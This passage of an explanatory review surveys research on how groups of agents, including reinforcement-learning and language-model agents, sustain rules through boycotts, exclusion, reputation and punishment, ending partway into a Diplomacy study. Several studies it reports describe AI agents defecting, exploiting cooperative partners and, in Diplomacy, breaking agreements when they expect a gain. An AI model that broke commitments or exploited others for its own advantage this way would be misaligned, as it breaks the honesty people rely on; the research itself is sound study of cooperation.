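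Informing was nearly useless on average for the same reason. It lowered the violation rate by 1.15 points when there were fewer rounds than agents, because enforcers quickly learned who the violators were. With more rounds than agents, violators had time to learn who the enforcers were, so informing raised the rate by 0.4 points. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that enforcers report only to agents they trust, or only at the start.

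Complete exclusion requires every neighbour of a violator to block it, so a single meek neighbour leaves the violator a way into the network. Blocking can also harm compliant agents by cutting them off from one another, if the violator or the enforcer is the only connection between two parts of the network. A violator in that position could use the threat of a split to deter enforcement.

The researchers fixed each agent's type, so none of these violators could start complying. The simulations show how much exclusion limits the damage violators do, but not whether it would lead them to comply.

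### Agents that learn whom to choose

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), every agent learned by Q-learning, purely from its own rewards. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector receives 4 instead of 5. At the start of each round, every agent chose a partner from all the others, seeing only what each had done in its most recent game. The two then played, each knowing the other's last action.

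An agent that remembers one action has four possible strategies. It can always cooperate, always defect, copy its partner's last action (tit-for-tat) or do the reverse. Averaged over 14 runs, the agents went through four phases:

1. For about 2,500 episodes, they learned to defect. They had not yet learned to choose partners well, so a good record brought no reward.
2. They then learned to choose partners that had cooperated, and to exploit them. Cooperators did at least get to play more often.
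3. From about episode 5,000, agents began to defect against partners with a record of defecting, and exploitation fell steeply. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit-for-tat.

When the experimenters paired agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Partner choice therefore led agents to cooperate even though they were free to defect. Sun and colleagues' experiments could not show this because their defectors were fixed.

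Exclusion was only partial, because an agent could not refuse a partner that chose it. A habitual defector could start one game in every round, whatever its record, and missed only the games that others would have started. In the games it did start, only retaliation could penalize it. A defector that picked a tit-for-tat agent received 1 instead of 4, while a cooperator that picked the same agent received 3. The experiment does not separate the effect of being passed over from the effect of retaliation.

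Showing only the last action also penalised the agents that retaliated. Other agents could not tell a tit-for-tat agent that had just punished a defector from an agent that had just cheated, so they were less likely to choose the tit-for-tat agent in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty but still benefited when others punished defectors, and they earned the most in the third phase. Anastassacos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cooperation would not have lasted without the tit-for-tat agents.

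The outcome also depended on how often agents acted at random. In the main runs, they did so in 5 per cent of games and 10 per cent of partner choices. When they explored less, they failed to reach cooperation even when given twice as many episodes. When they explored more, they went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

Everyone in a prisoner's dilemma knows which action is defection, but in trade, two buyers may disagree about whether a seller's delivery is acceptable. Their disagreement matters if a boycott works only when both take part. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, model this situation with one seller, two buyers and no authority that can punish anyone.

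In each period, each buyer pays a price $P$ in advance for a good that costs the seller $c$ to deliver properly. From time to time, the seller has a chance to save that cost by delivering something the buyer considers worthless. Both buyers see what the seller does, and either can respond by buying nothing in the next period. An honest sale earns the seller $P-c$, so the boycott deters it when:

$$\text{one buyer boycotts: } c\leq\delta(P-c)\qquad\qquad \text{both boycott: } c\leq2\delta(P-c)$$

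Suppose that the price is 10, the cost is 5.5 and $\delta$ is 0.9. The seller saves 5.5 by cheating. If one buyer then stays away, the seller loses a later sale worth 4.05 today, so it still gains by cheating. If both stay away, it loses 8.1, which is more than it saved.

A lone boycott is therefore pointless, and it also leaves the buyer worse off. Suppose a proper delivery is worth 20 to the buyer and the seller has a chance to cheat in 30 per cent of deals. Even if the seller cheats whenever it can, the buyer gains 4 a period on average by trading (0.7 × 20 − 10), and it gives this up by boycotting. Neither buyer will boycott unless it expects the other to join, and the two cannot meet to arrange a joint boycott. They may also disagree about whether the seller has cheated, because each judges deliveries by its own private standard.

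Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a public classification of conduct, which they call a common logic. Examples are medieval merchant law and the customs of a village as its elders state them. The institution behind it only has to give everyone the same answer about whether a given delivery was wrongful, and it needs no power to punish.

In their equilibrium, a buyer that has seen a wrongful delivery boycotts the seller for two periods and announces the classification it is using. The other buyer joins in the second period if that classification suits it well enough. From then on, the seller expects to lose both buyers whenever it commits a wrong under the classification, so it stops committing such wrongs. If it does commit another, each buyer has a reason to join the boycott even when the other was the victim. A buyer that didn't join would reveal that the classification no longer suited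 it. The other buyer would then stop boycotting, and the seller could cheat both.

The classification need not match either buyer's own standard closely. With the numbers above, the second buyer gains by joining if the classification covers at least 7 per cent of the deliveries that buyer would call wrongful. The first buyer boycotts for longer and risks doing so alone, so it needs coverage of at least 16 per cent if it is sure the second will join, and at least 31 per cent if it thinks the chance is even.

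These low figures depend on patience. If $\delta$ falls to 0.7, a joint boycott still deters the seller, but the first buyer needs the classification to cover 69 per cent even if it is sure of the other's support. If the chance of support is only even, the first buyer will not start a boycott.

Hadfield and Weingast argue that this explains why laws tend to be general, stable and public. If a classification protected only the first buyer, the second would have no reason to join a boycott. If the classification kept changing, a boycott today would give no assurance about the future.

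The apple quota already provides a stable public classification through its shared detector. The diminishing-reward rule meets the other requirement less well, because the strong agent's compliance barely benefits the weaker agents. The model also shows only that joint boycotts can be an equilibrium. If neither buyer expects the other to join, neither boycotts, which is also stable.

### Why permanent exclusion discourages honest reports

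In Hadfield and Weingast's model, buyers see every delivery, but in other settings often only the victim knows that somebody has cheated. The others can then exclude the cheat only if the victim tells them. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, find that the victim often would not want to tell them if exclusion is permanent.

Their example has three players, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, and the third player doesn't see what happens. At each meeting, both choose how much effort to put in. An effort of $a$ reduces the player's own payoff by $a^2$ and raises the partner's by $a+a^2$. If both make the same effort $a$, each ends up with $a$. If one makes no effort while the other makes effort $a$, the one who shirks gets $a+a^2$. More effort by both players benefits both, but it also increases the temptation to shirk.

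Suppose each pair meets once a month on average and the players discount the future at a rate of 0.5 a month. A continuing relationship is worth $2a$ to each partner, and a player who shirks gains $a^2$. If only the victim punishes, the shirker loses $2a$, so the pair can sustain an effort of up to 2. If the third player always found out and joined in the punishment, the shirker would lose $4a$, and all three could sustain an effort of up to 4.

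Ann could shirk on Bob and then on Carol before Bob had spoken to Carol. Allowing for this, the threat of permanent exclusion would deter Ann from shirking at efforts of up to about 2.57, provided that Bob told the truth.

But Bob does better by keeping quiet. If he tells Carol, they both exclude Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only their relationship with each other left to lose, so they can sustain an effort of at most 2, and that relationship is worth 2 + 4 = 6 to Bob from that meeting onward. If he says nothing, Carol exerts her usual effort of 2.57, and Bob can shirk and get 2.57 + 2.57², or about 9.2. He tells the truth only if the usual effort is 2 or less, which each pair could have sustained without the third player.

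Ali and Miller prove that, in groups of any size, when players share information voluntarily and exclude cheats permanently, nobody can expect to earn more than they would if each victim punished alone. Ann's exclusion leaves Bob with less to lose, so he would rather cheat Carol than tell her what Ann did.

Forgiveness restores his incentive. If Ann will return to the group at some point, Bob can look forward to dealing with her again. He would lose that prospect for a while if he cheated Carol and had to wait for forgiveness himself. Let $n$ be the number of players, $\lambda$ the rate at which each pair meets and $r$ the discount rate. Temporary exclusion can achieve strictly more than permanent exclusion whenever

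$$r<2\lambda(n-3)$$

Four players are enough with the rates in the example. In Ali and Miller's construction, each offender returns at its own random time. If all offenders returned at the same time, the scheme would do no better than punishment by victims alone.

Temporary exclusion can still deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with $\delta=0.9$, an agent that misses a single round loses 2.7, more than the 2 it gains by cheating. Readmission also gives a defector a reason to reform, which it would lack if one breach excluded it permanently.

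The problem in this model comes from players withholding information, since they cannot lie. It disappears if everyone knows when each pair has met and the players can prove what happened, because others would then take silence about a meeting as a sign of guilt. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could file a signed and dated notice before each interaction, which software agents could do automatically. Proving only that they had met would not help, because the cheat and the victim would both prefer to claim that nothing had gone wrong.

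Honest reporting is also easier when only one side can profit by cheating. Ali and Miller (2022) show in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* that, in this case, the need for truthful reports does not limit the volume of trade. They recommend arrangements in which one side moves first. For example, Hadfield and Weingast's buyers pay in advance, so they cannot cheat the seller and gain nothing by hiding its offences.

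### Exclusion among language-model agents

Agents built on language models can pass on reports in ordinary language. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such reports help them withhold cooperation from defectors. In the main game, one agent in each pair can give up $c$ so that the other gains a larger amount $b$. The agents then swap roles and change partners, and no pair meets twice. Nobody can repay a favour directly, so a selfish agent will give only if doing so makes others more likely to give to it.

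An agent that refuses to give saves $c$ at once. If the others then refuse to give to it, it loses $b$ in the next round, saves $c$ in the round after, and continues to alternate between the two. Summing the discounted amounts gives the exclusion condition, $\delta b\geq c$, under which giving is worthwhile.

The experimenters told each agent to maximise its own long-term reward. In one condition, the receiver could post a public message, in one of five graded tones, about what the giver had done. The table shows how often agents gave, averaged over five runs.

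| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning mode) | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat mode) | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip increased giving in every model, although results for Qwen3 and Gemini varied widely between runs (standard errors of 24 and 22 percentage points). When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip. This fits the theory, because an agent has no future dealings to lose in the last round, and agents who expect defection then have no reason to cooperate in earlier rounds. All eight models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

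To test exclusion directly, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave and never posted. The other agents gave to it less and less as reports of its behaviour accumulated. The researchers also replaced the written messages with a 1 or 0. Giving dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention about which number meant approval, much as one would expect from Hadfield and Weingast's model.

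The game avoids the difficulty that Ali and Miller describe. A receiver never meets the same giver again, so it loses no future dealings by exposing a defector. Its message also reaches everyone at once, which leaves it no uninformed partner to exploit. Agents with lasting private relationships might be less willing to expose defectors.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents that tracked reputations formed dense clusters of cooperators and left defectors isolated. Agents without reputations formed only sparse connections. The agents mostly shared praise rather than criticism, so a newcomer might be hard to tell from a past defector.

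Agents that can drop a partner may not do so. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin et al., 2026), eight agents played 16 rounds on a network. In each round, an agent could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or keep its money. Agents then had chances to drop links or add new ones. A link to a defector costs a cooperator 5 cents a round and brings nothing back, so dropping it would save money.

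Each group had eight agents, two running each of four small models. On one type of network, the two agents running Phi3 gave only 28 per cent of the time, while those running Mistral and Llama3 gave at least 94 per cent of the time. If the other six agents had cut off both Phi3 agents, the average number of links per agent could not have been higher than 4. Instead it rose from 6.25 to 6.5, out of a possible 7, so the others had hardly excluded anyone. Fardnia and colleagues did not run the game on a fixed network for comparison, so it is unclear whether the freedom to change partners affected cooperation at all.

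## Why a compliant agent would pay to boycott

An agent that follows the rule but never boycotts anyone is a second-order free rider. It benefits if the others' boycott makes a defector reform, but it gives up no apples itself. If every compliant agent behaves this way, nobody boycotts and the defector keeps its gains. Making the boycott more damaging does not remove the problem. In the model of *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), punishers are at a disadvantage because punishing lowers their own payoff, however large the loss they inflict.

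The quota experiment gives a rough measure of the temptation to leave the boycott to others. At a boycotting ratio of 1, each of the four compliant agents gives up about 26 apples an episode and takes about 43 from the defector. The defector needs to lose only 79 for complying to become the better choice. If the boycotters' effects simply add up, two of them are enough, and the other two could return to ordinary harvesting.

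If only two agents boycott, neither can stop without letting the defector profit, but each has little to gain by continuing. A compliant agent gathers only 8.7 more apples an episode when the defector reforms than when it cheats without being boycotted. It needs about three episodes in which everyone complies to recover what it lost in one episode of boycott. Someone who owned all four compliant agents would need just as many episodes to recover, but could not leave the boycotting to anyone else.

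### Sun and colleagues' answers

Sun and colleagues write that compliant agents are "highly motivated to comply" because they can then help to suppress defectors. This is true of an agent that already trains on the boycott reward. But an agent rewarded only for its own apples gains nothing from a defector's loss itself, and the objection is about why anyone would replace that reward with the boycott reward. The experiments can't show why, because Sun and colleagues picked the compliant agents at random and assigned their reward functions, so no compliant agent could decline to boycott.

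They also say the framework should benefit an agent in the long run. It might if a short boycott produced lasting compliance. But an agent that left the boycott to others would receive the same long-run benefit without the initial loss.

A better answer is to treat boycotting as part of the rule, as the paper's conclusion suggests. An agent that keeps the quota but does not boycott is then also a defector, and the others should boycott it too, which would penalize free riding.

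This would require a different detector, because a free rider stays within the quota and counting apples would not identify it. As with the diminishing-reward rule, the others would have to infer the breach from the agent's behaviour, such as how often it contests an apple that the defector is about to reach. But an honest boycotter might also leave such an apple alone because it is too far away.

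Even with a perfect detector, punishing a free rider could make the boycott too weak to deter the original defector. Suppose three agents boycott the agent that breaks the quota and the fourth does not. By the estimate above, the quota-breaker loses about 129 apples, which is enough to deter it. If the detector also flags the free rider, the three boycotters divide their effort between two targets, and each target loses about 64. That is more than the free rider saved, so it now has a reason to join the boycott, but less than the 79 the quota-breaker gained, so the quota-breaker has a reason to continue. A separate, smaller penalty for free riders would reduce this problem, but the boycott formula gives every flagged agent the same weight.

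### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

When somebody breaks a rule, a self-interested agent will not join a boycott if it would lose more by boycotting than it could hope to gain. A potential defector that understands this will ignore the threat of a boycott. Game theorists say that such a threat is not credible. A Nash equilibrium can still depend on such threats, because nobody has to carry them out as long as everyone complies. Subgame perfection is a stricter standard, which requires each agent's plan to be in its interest at every point in the game, including after a violation.

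Fixing the reward in advance makes the boycott credible. At a ratio of 1, each agent's mental reward for an episode is about 58 if all four boycott the defector and about −87 if all four ignore it, so the agents prefer a joint boycott to none, even though they gather fewer apples when they boycott.

But the agents' owners may care only about apples. Once a defector appeared, an owner could retrain its agent to ignore the defector and leave the boycott to the other agents. Fixing the reward therefore moves the free-rider problem from the agents to their owners, and the commitment lasts only as long as owners cannot change the reward or choose not to.

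Threatening a learning agent with a boycott also means large losses for the boycotters. A defector that learns by trial and error reforms only after it has lost apples, so the others have to carry out the boycott until it learns. If that took 1,000 episodes, each boycotter would need about 3,000 episodes of compliance to make up its losses.

An agent that meets many potential defectors may have a stronger motive to boycott. Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, gives the example of New Zealand's refusal in 1985 to admit an American destroyer without an assurance that it carried no nuclear weapons. He suggests that the United States responded strongly to discourage other allies from doing the same, not because it cared much about New Zealand's ports. Similarly, an owner with agents in many orchards might start a boycott in one to discourage defection in the others, a benefit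 that an owner with one agent in one orchard could not expect.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod also studied what happens when groups punish members who refuse to punish. He began with a simulated "norms game" in which 20 players have four chances each to defect, for instance by cheating in an exam. A defector gains 3 points and every other player loses 1. Each of the others sees the defection with probability $S$, which varies between opportunities and which the player knows before deciding whether to defect. Anyone who sees the defection can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector.

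Each player has a boldness, which is the highest chance of being seen at which it will still defect, and a vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. After each round of play, more successful players leave more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. Boldness fell at first, because defectors were likely to meet vengeful players. Vengefulness then declined, because each punishment lowered the punisher's own payoff and brought no benefit in return. Once few players punished, boldness could rise again. Two runs ended with widespread defection and almost no punishment, and two others ended with little of either. Only one still had a moderate level of vengefulness.

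Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that players must punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. A player caught breaking this rule also loses 9 points, and the punisher again loses 2. Compliance became firmly established in all five runs, because players now punished defectors to protect themselves, and defecting no longer left a player better off. One of his real-world examples is the American sanctions of 1982 against foreign companies that went on supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. The companies were sanctioned for refusing to join in punishing the original offender, the Soviet Union.

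A metanorm raises the question of who punishes the players that fail to enforce it. Axelrod avoided this regress by assuming that a player is as vengeful towards non-punishers as towards defectors, so no player could save money by punishing only defectors. He guessed that people who are angrier at one offence are also angrier at the other, but he acknowledged that the system could unravel if they were not. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, describe another way to limit the regress, in which everyone pays into a common punishment fund before the game starts. Anyone who does not pay can then be identified even if nobody has defected. But they regard such a fund as a first step towards central punishment, which the orchard does not have.

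Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations were also too few and too short to show the long-run outcome. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, compliance almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With the metanorm, compliance was nearly universal after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

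The payoffs show why. Suppose that every player always punishes. A player that defects gains 3 points while each rival loses 1, so it moves 4 points ahead. On average it then loses $9\times19\times S=171S$ in punishment, and each rival spends $2S$ on punishing it. Its net advantage over a rival is

$$4-171S+2S=4-169S$$

Defection therefore gives a player an advantage only when $S$ is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent, so the remaining defections are ones that hardly anyone sees.

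But when a defection is unlikely to be seen, a player who ignores it is also unlikely to be noticed. In the model, each of the 18 remaining players notices the failure to punish with the same probability $S$. A player who ignores the defection therefore loses $9\times18\times S=162S$ points on average, while a player who punishes it always loses 2. Ignoring it loses fewer points on average when $S$ is below about 1.2 per cent. If boldness then drifts a little lower than usual, forgiving players start to do better than vengeful ones, and enforcement weakens until defection is advantageous again.

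A stronger temptation to defect can therefore make the norm last longer. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10, compliance survived in almost all runs. Players defected at values of $S$ up to 6.5 per cent, so others more often caught players who left a defection unpunished.

The result was fragile in other ways. Galan and Izquierdo divided both metanorm payoffs by ten, reasoning that people rarely treat tolerating an offence as severely as the offence itself. Compliance then collapsed quickly. It also collapsed sooner with a lower mutation rate, or with a different rule for how the more successful players reproduced.

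Some of these collapses began after a period with no defections. Vengeful and forgiving players earn the same when nobody defects, so nothing keeps vengefulness high, and it may have drifted too low by the time somebody does. Agents trained to boycott would face a similar risk if they kept learning in a fully compliant orchard. An owner who switched off the boycott reward there would lose no apples, and nobody would notice until the next violation.

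### Agents that learn whether to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether learning agents would give up reward to punish others. Populations of five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each agent had up to three deep Q-networks: one for choosing a partner, one for playing and one for deciding whether to punish. Each run lasted 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition 20 times.

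With direct punishment, each player could punish the partner it had just played. With third-party punishment, two uninvolved agents each judged one of the players. Some populations had both forms. In half of the conditions, agents also chose their partners using a public reputation score, while in the others the simulation paired them at random. Cooperating raised an agent's score by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.

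Every punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from its target. If the target had defected, the punisher then received 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

When punishing a defector meant a net loss, no population learned to punish or cooperate. A good reputation and the chance to attract partners did not make up for the 3-point loss. When punishing brought a net gain, all six combinations of mechanisms led to cooperation. The agents punished only when the environment rewarded them for it, so they did not solve the second-order problem themselves.

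Punishment may have failed when it carried a net loss partly because of how the agents learned. The punishment network received only the last moves of the two players being evaluated, and no reputations, so it could hardly learn that punishing defectors would bring better partners in a later episode. Dasgupta and Musolesi had left reputations out because including them led agents to punish badly and defect more. Partner choice also gave punishers little advantage. Even when punishing was profitable, agents learned to choose cooperators but did not generally prefer punishers to non-punishers, so an agent could attract partners just by cooperating.

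Populations with both direct and third-party punishment cooperated soonest and most often, but earned the least total reward. They had two chances to punish after every game and never stopped punishing cooperators. Each such mistake took 13 points from the two agents involved. Direct punishment with partner choice brought the highest total reward, followed closely by direct punishment alone. These agents learned to punish only defectors, and punished less as defection became rarer, but about a tenth of the population was still defecting at the end.

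### When punishment pays the punisher

Axelrod had already suggested that people might come to feel a gain from punishing, and called such people self-righteous busybodies. The boycott reward creates something like this feeling, but the boycotter still loses apples. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's profitable version, the punisher receives the same kind of points it earns by playing.

They compare this payment to legal systems in which a punisher may take an offender's property. The comparison does not fit the amounts, because a punished defector loses 3 points and the punisher receives 12, so most of the payment has to come from outside the population. Without an authority to supply it, punishing would be worthwhile only if punishers could take something from the defector that was worth more than the effort. The agents in the orchard can reach an apple before a defector does, but they cannot take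 apples it has already picked.

Rewarding agents for punishing also gives them a motive to punish whether or not anyone has done wrong. Tang, Kong and colleagues (*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, 2026) saw this in a game where two agents collect coins. One method they tested adds a bonus for punishing in line with a group consensus, much like the reward of Vinitsky and colleagues' norm-learning agents. Both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents had less opportunity to do this, because the environment tracked who had defected and rewarded agents only for punishing defectors.

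### Punishment as a fixed rule

Tang and colleagues reject such bonuses as unrealistic. In their method, the punisher always loses something by punishing, and a formula determines whom the agent punishes and how severely.

The agents have no built-in definition of defection, so each agent $i$ trains a network to predict which of agent $j$'s possible actions would hurt $i$ most in the current situation. The network assigns a probability to each action, and its training reward rises as $i$'s reward falls. A bonus for spreading out the probabilities keeps it from settling on one action too early. If $j$ has ten possible actions, $i$ treats an action as a defection when its probability exceeds one tenth. This method identifies harm to $i$, which is not always the same as breaking a rule. For example, it might count a rival as defecting for lawfully picking the last apple.

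The fine grows with the predicted harm. In one version of the public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a common pot, a player could give its whole endowment of 1, or 0.2, 0.1 or nothing. A player that gave nothing received the full fine, one that gave 0.1 received 79 per cent of it, one that gave 0.2 received 70 per cent, and one that gave its whole endowment received no fine.

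The agent also punishes less often when punishment does not work. It divides time into windows and checks whether $j$ defected less often after being punished. If punishment failed in three of the last ten windows, for example, the agent punishes later defections with probability 0.7. It therefore gradually stops giving up its own reward to punish an opponent that always defects.

Tang and colleagues argue that their agents will converge to cooperation in the public goods game. Each of $n$ players has an endowment $e$. The game multiplies the contributions by $r$ and divides the result equally. Let $p_c$ be the probability that each other player contributes, $\delta$ the fine that one player can impose (not the discount factor, as in the discussion of exclusion) and $b$ the expected cost of punishing others. The expected rewards are:

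$$\text{contribute: } p_c\frac{(n-1)er}{n}+\frac{er}{n}-e-b$$

$$\text{keep: } p_c\frac{(n-1)er}{n}-(n-1)\delta-b$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of contributing:

$$\frac{er}{n}-e+(n-1)\delta$$

With five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, this is $0.6-1+4\delta$, which is positive when $\delta>0.1$.

The cost $b$ cancels because an agent that punishes pays it whether or not it contributes. The calculation therefore compares contributing with keeping the money, not punishing with not punishing. An agent that contributed but did not punish would avoid $b$ and earn more in that round than one that did both. The proof shows that a population of committed punishers will cooperate, but not why an agent would remain a punisher.

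The same algebra shows how easily an agent could leave the punishing to others. If only $m$ players punish, contributing is a player's better choice when $m\delta>0.4$. Tang and colleagues used a fine of 0.7 in their main public goods experiment, so one punisher that always imposed the full fine would deter a player from withholding its contribution. The others could stop punishing and save 0.7 for each fine they would have imposed.

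In practice, the cost of punishing also affected whether the agents learned to cooperate. With a fine of 0.3 or more, they cooperated fully at every cost tested, up to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less, although under the formula 0.2 is enough at any cost. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a high cost making cooperation harder to learn when the fine is weak. The formula also assumes that everyone always imposes the full fine. When the full fine is 0.2, contributing is no longer worthwhile if the average fine falls below 0.1, which could happen if agents stopped punishing too early.

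The experiments compared the boycott method with seven others in four grid games, using five training runs for each. In the coin game, collecting a coin of the partner's colour makes the partner lose 2 points. In the snowdrift game, any of four agents can take a penalty to clear snow for everyone's benefit. In the stag hunt, agents share a large prize if at least two hunt together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the foraging game, some agents can eat forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of the other agents' berries.

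Tang and colleagues' agents learned to avoid their partners' coins and to clear all the snow faster than the comparison agents. They also learned to hunt stags together and were the only ones to stop the eating of forbidden berries. Most of the other agents could punish as an ordinary action but never learned to do so effectively, much like Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents when punishing meant a loss. The reported totals leave out the fines and what agents lost by imposing them, so they don't show whether punishment was worthwhile during training.

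Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the group's total reward, again without punishment costs.

| Game | Full method | Punishment never lapses | Untrained defection predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 24.63 | 24.62 | 0.01 |
| Snowdrift | 119.62 | 119.46 | 31.80 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 18.96 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.28 | 438.76 | 60.65 |

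Nearly all of the benefit came from identifying defections correctly. Letting punishment lapse made almost no difference when all the agents used the same method, because they soon stopped defecting. It reduced agents' losses from punishing opponents with fixed behaviour, but punishment could not stop those opponents from defecting.

A boycott could borrow this feature. Sun and colleagues' agents keep boycotting for as long as the detector flags someone, but an agent that stopped after repeated failures would limit its losses. A patient defector might then keep defecting until the others gave up. The free-rider problem would also remain, since an agent that never boycotted would lose even less.

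### Language models with the option to punish

Agents built on language models can read the rules of a game and decide for themselves whether to punish, without a fixed formula. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined an institution that either allowed sanctions or did not, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them among the members of that institution. In the institution with sanctions, each agent could spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

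Deterrence would have taken few tokens. If all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, one that keeps its 20 tokens ends up about 15.4 better off than if it had contributed them. The other six could take away 18 by spending one punishment token each. But every agent would prefer the others to spend theirs.

The table shows some of the results, along with those of an earlier experiment on people. The share of people in the sanctioning institution is for the final rounds only.

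| Group | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning institution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Most of the models without special training in reasoning joined the sanctioning institution and contributed well, but they mainly handed out rewards. GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Their groups contained no free riders, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as agents that give 5 tokens or fewer, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether they would pay to stop a determined defector. In the groups of o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, 69 per cent of decisions were to give 5 tokens or fewer. Its written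 explanations included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the difference between the two types may not have lasted.

In more recent tests, some models were willing to pay for punishment but used it badly. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), models bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of runs. Yet final contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, and they fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. Two small Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions did not change. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models often punished conspicuous contributors. The option to punish lowered the models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens but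 raised people's by about 12.

Training on a shared objective may change this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards. In a public goods game with a punishment stage, it contributed 94 to 97 per cent of its endowment throughout training. Without that stage, its contributions peaked at 81 per cent, fell to 31 per cent and recovered to only about half. But the original objection concerned self-interested agents. A model rewarded for the group's success has a reason to contribute to enforcement that the owner of a single harvesting agent lacks.

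Agents may also fail to adopt enforcement when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), groups of six language-model agents proposed rules and voted on them, in 30 runs across three games. In the public goods game, a player could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. No group in any game proposed or adopted a rule that members should pay to punish one another. One proposal set a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions but did not specify who would impose it. An automated search that tested rules from outside the group did find a rule that agents should spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum.

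Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to approve sanctions against their own members. But the game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, which could also explain this reluctance. An agent that paid to punish a free rider moved closer to elimination, while every other member of the group shared the benefit.

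## Defectors that adapt to the threat: evidence from the game of Diplomacy

Sun and colleagues fixed the defector's type in the orchard, so it could not keep the quota for most of an episode and then break it once a boycott could do little harm. A more capable agent might do this. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues tested the possibility in the board game Diplomacy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022). The threat of sanctions led their adapting agent to keep nearly all of its agreements, but the agent still broke a few late in the game.

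### The game and its agents

Diplomacy has seven players, who command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Each tries to control most of the supply centres, provinces of special value. Two units of equal strength block each other, so an attacker often needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. The players negotiate before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The game's rules don't require players to keep their agreements, so the regulation at issue here is to keep them. Moves are public, so an agent always knows when a partner has broken an agreement.

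Kramár and colleagues started from agents that could play but not negotiate. Each agent has a policy network, which suggests moves, and a value network, which estimates every player's chance of winning from a position. The networks learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning, and did not change during the experiments. To choose a move, an agent samples several candidates, simulates the next turn for each and picks the one that gives it the best estimated chance of winning.

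The researchers then added two protocols for making agreements, which cover only the coming turn. The Mutual Proposal protocol lets two players agree not to attack each other. In the Propose-Choose protocol, two players agree on the exact moves of all their units, and each player can make only one such agreement per turn. Agents that negotiated and kept their agreements won more often than agents that could not communicate, by a factor of up to 1.56 with Mutual Proposal and up to 2.49 with Propose-Choose.

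Kramár and colleagues call agents that break agreements deviators. They compared five types of agent:

| Agent | Its own agreements | Response when a partner breaks one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps them all | None |
| Simple Deviator | Ignores them when it moves | None |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks them whenever it expects an immediate gain | None |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps them all | Refuses all further agreements with that partner |
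| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps them all | Tries to lower that partner's chance of winning |

After agent $j$ breaks an agreement with it, Sanctioning Agent $i$ chooses the move that maximises

$$V_i(s')-\alpha V_j(s')$$

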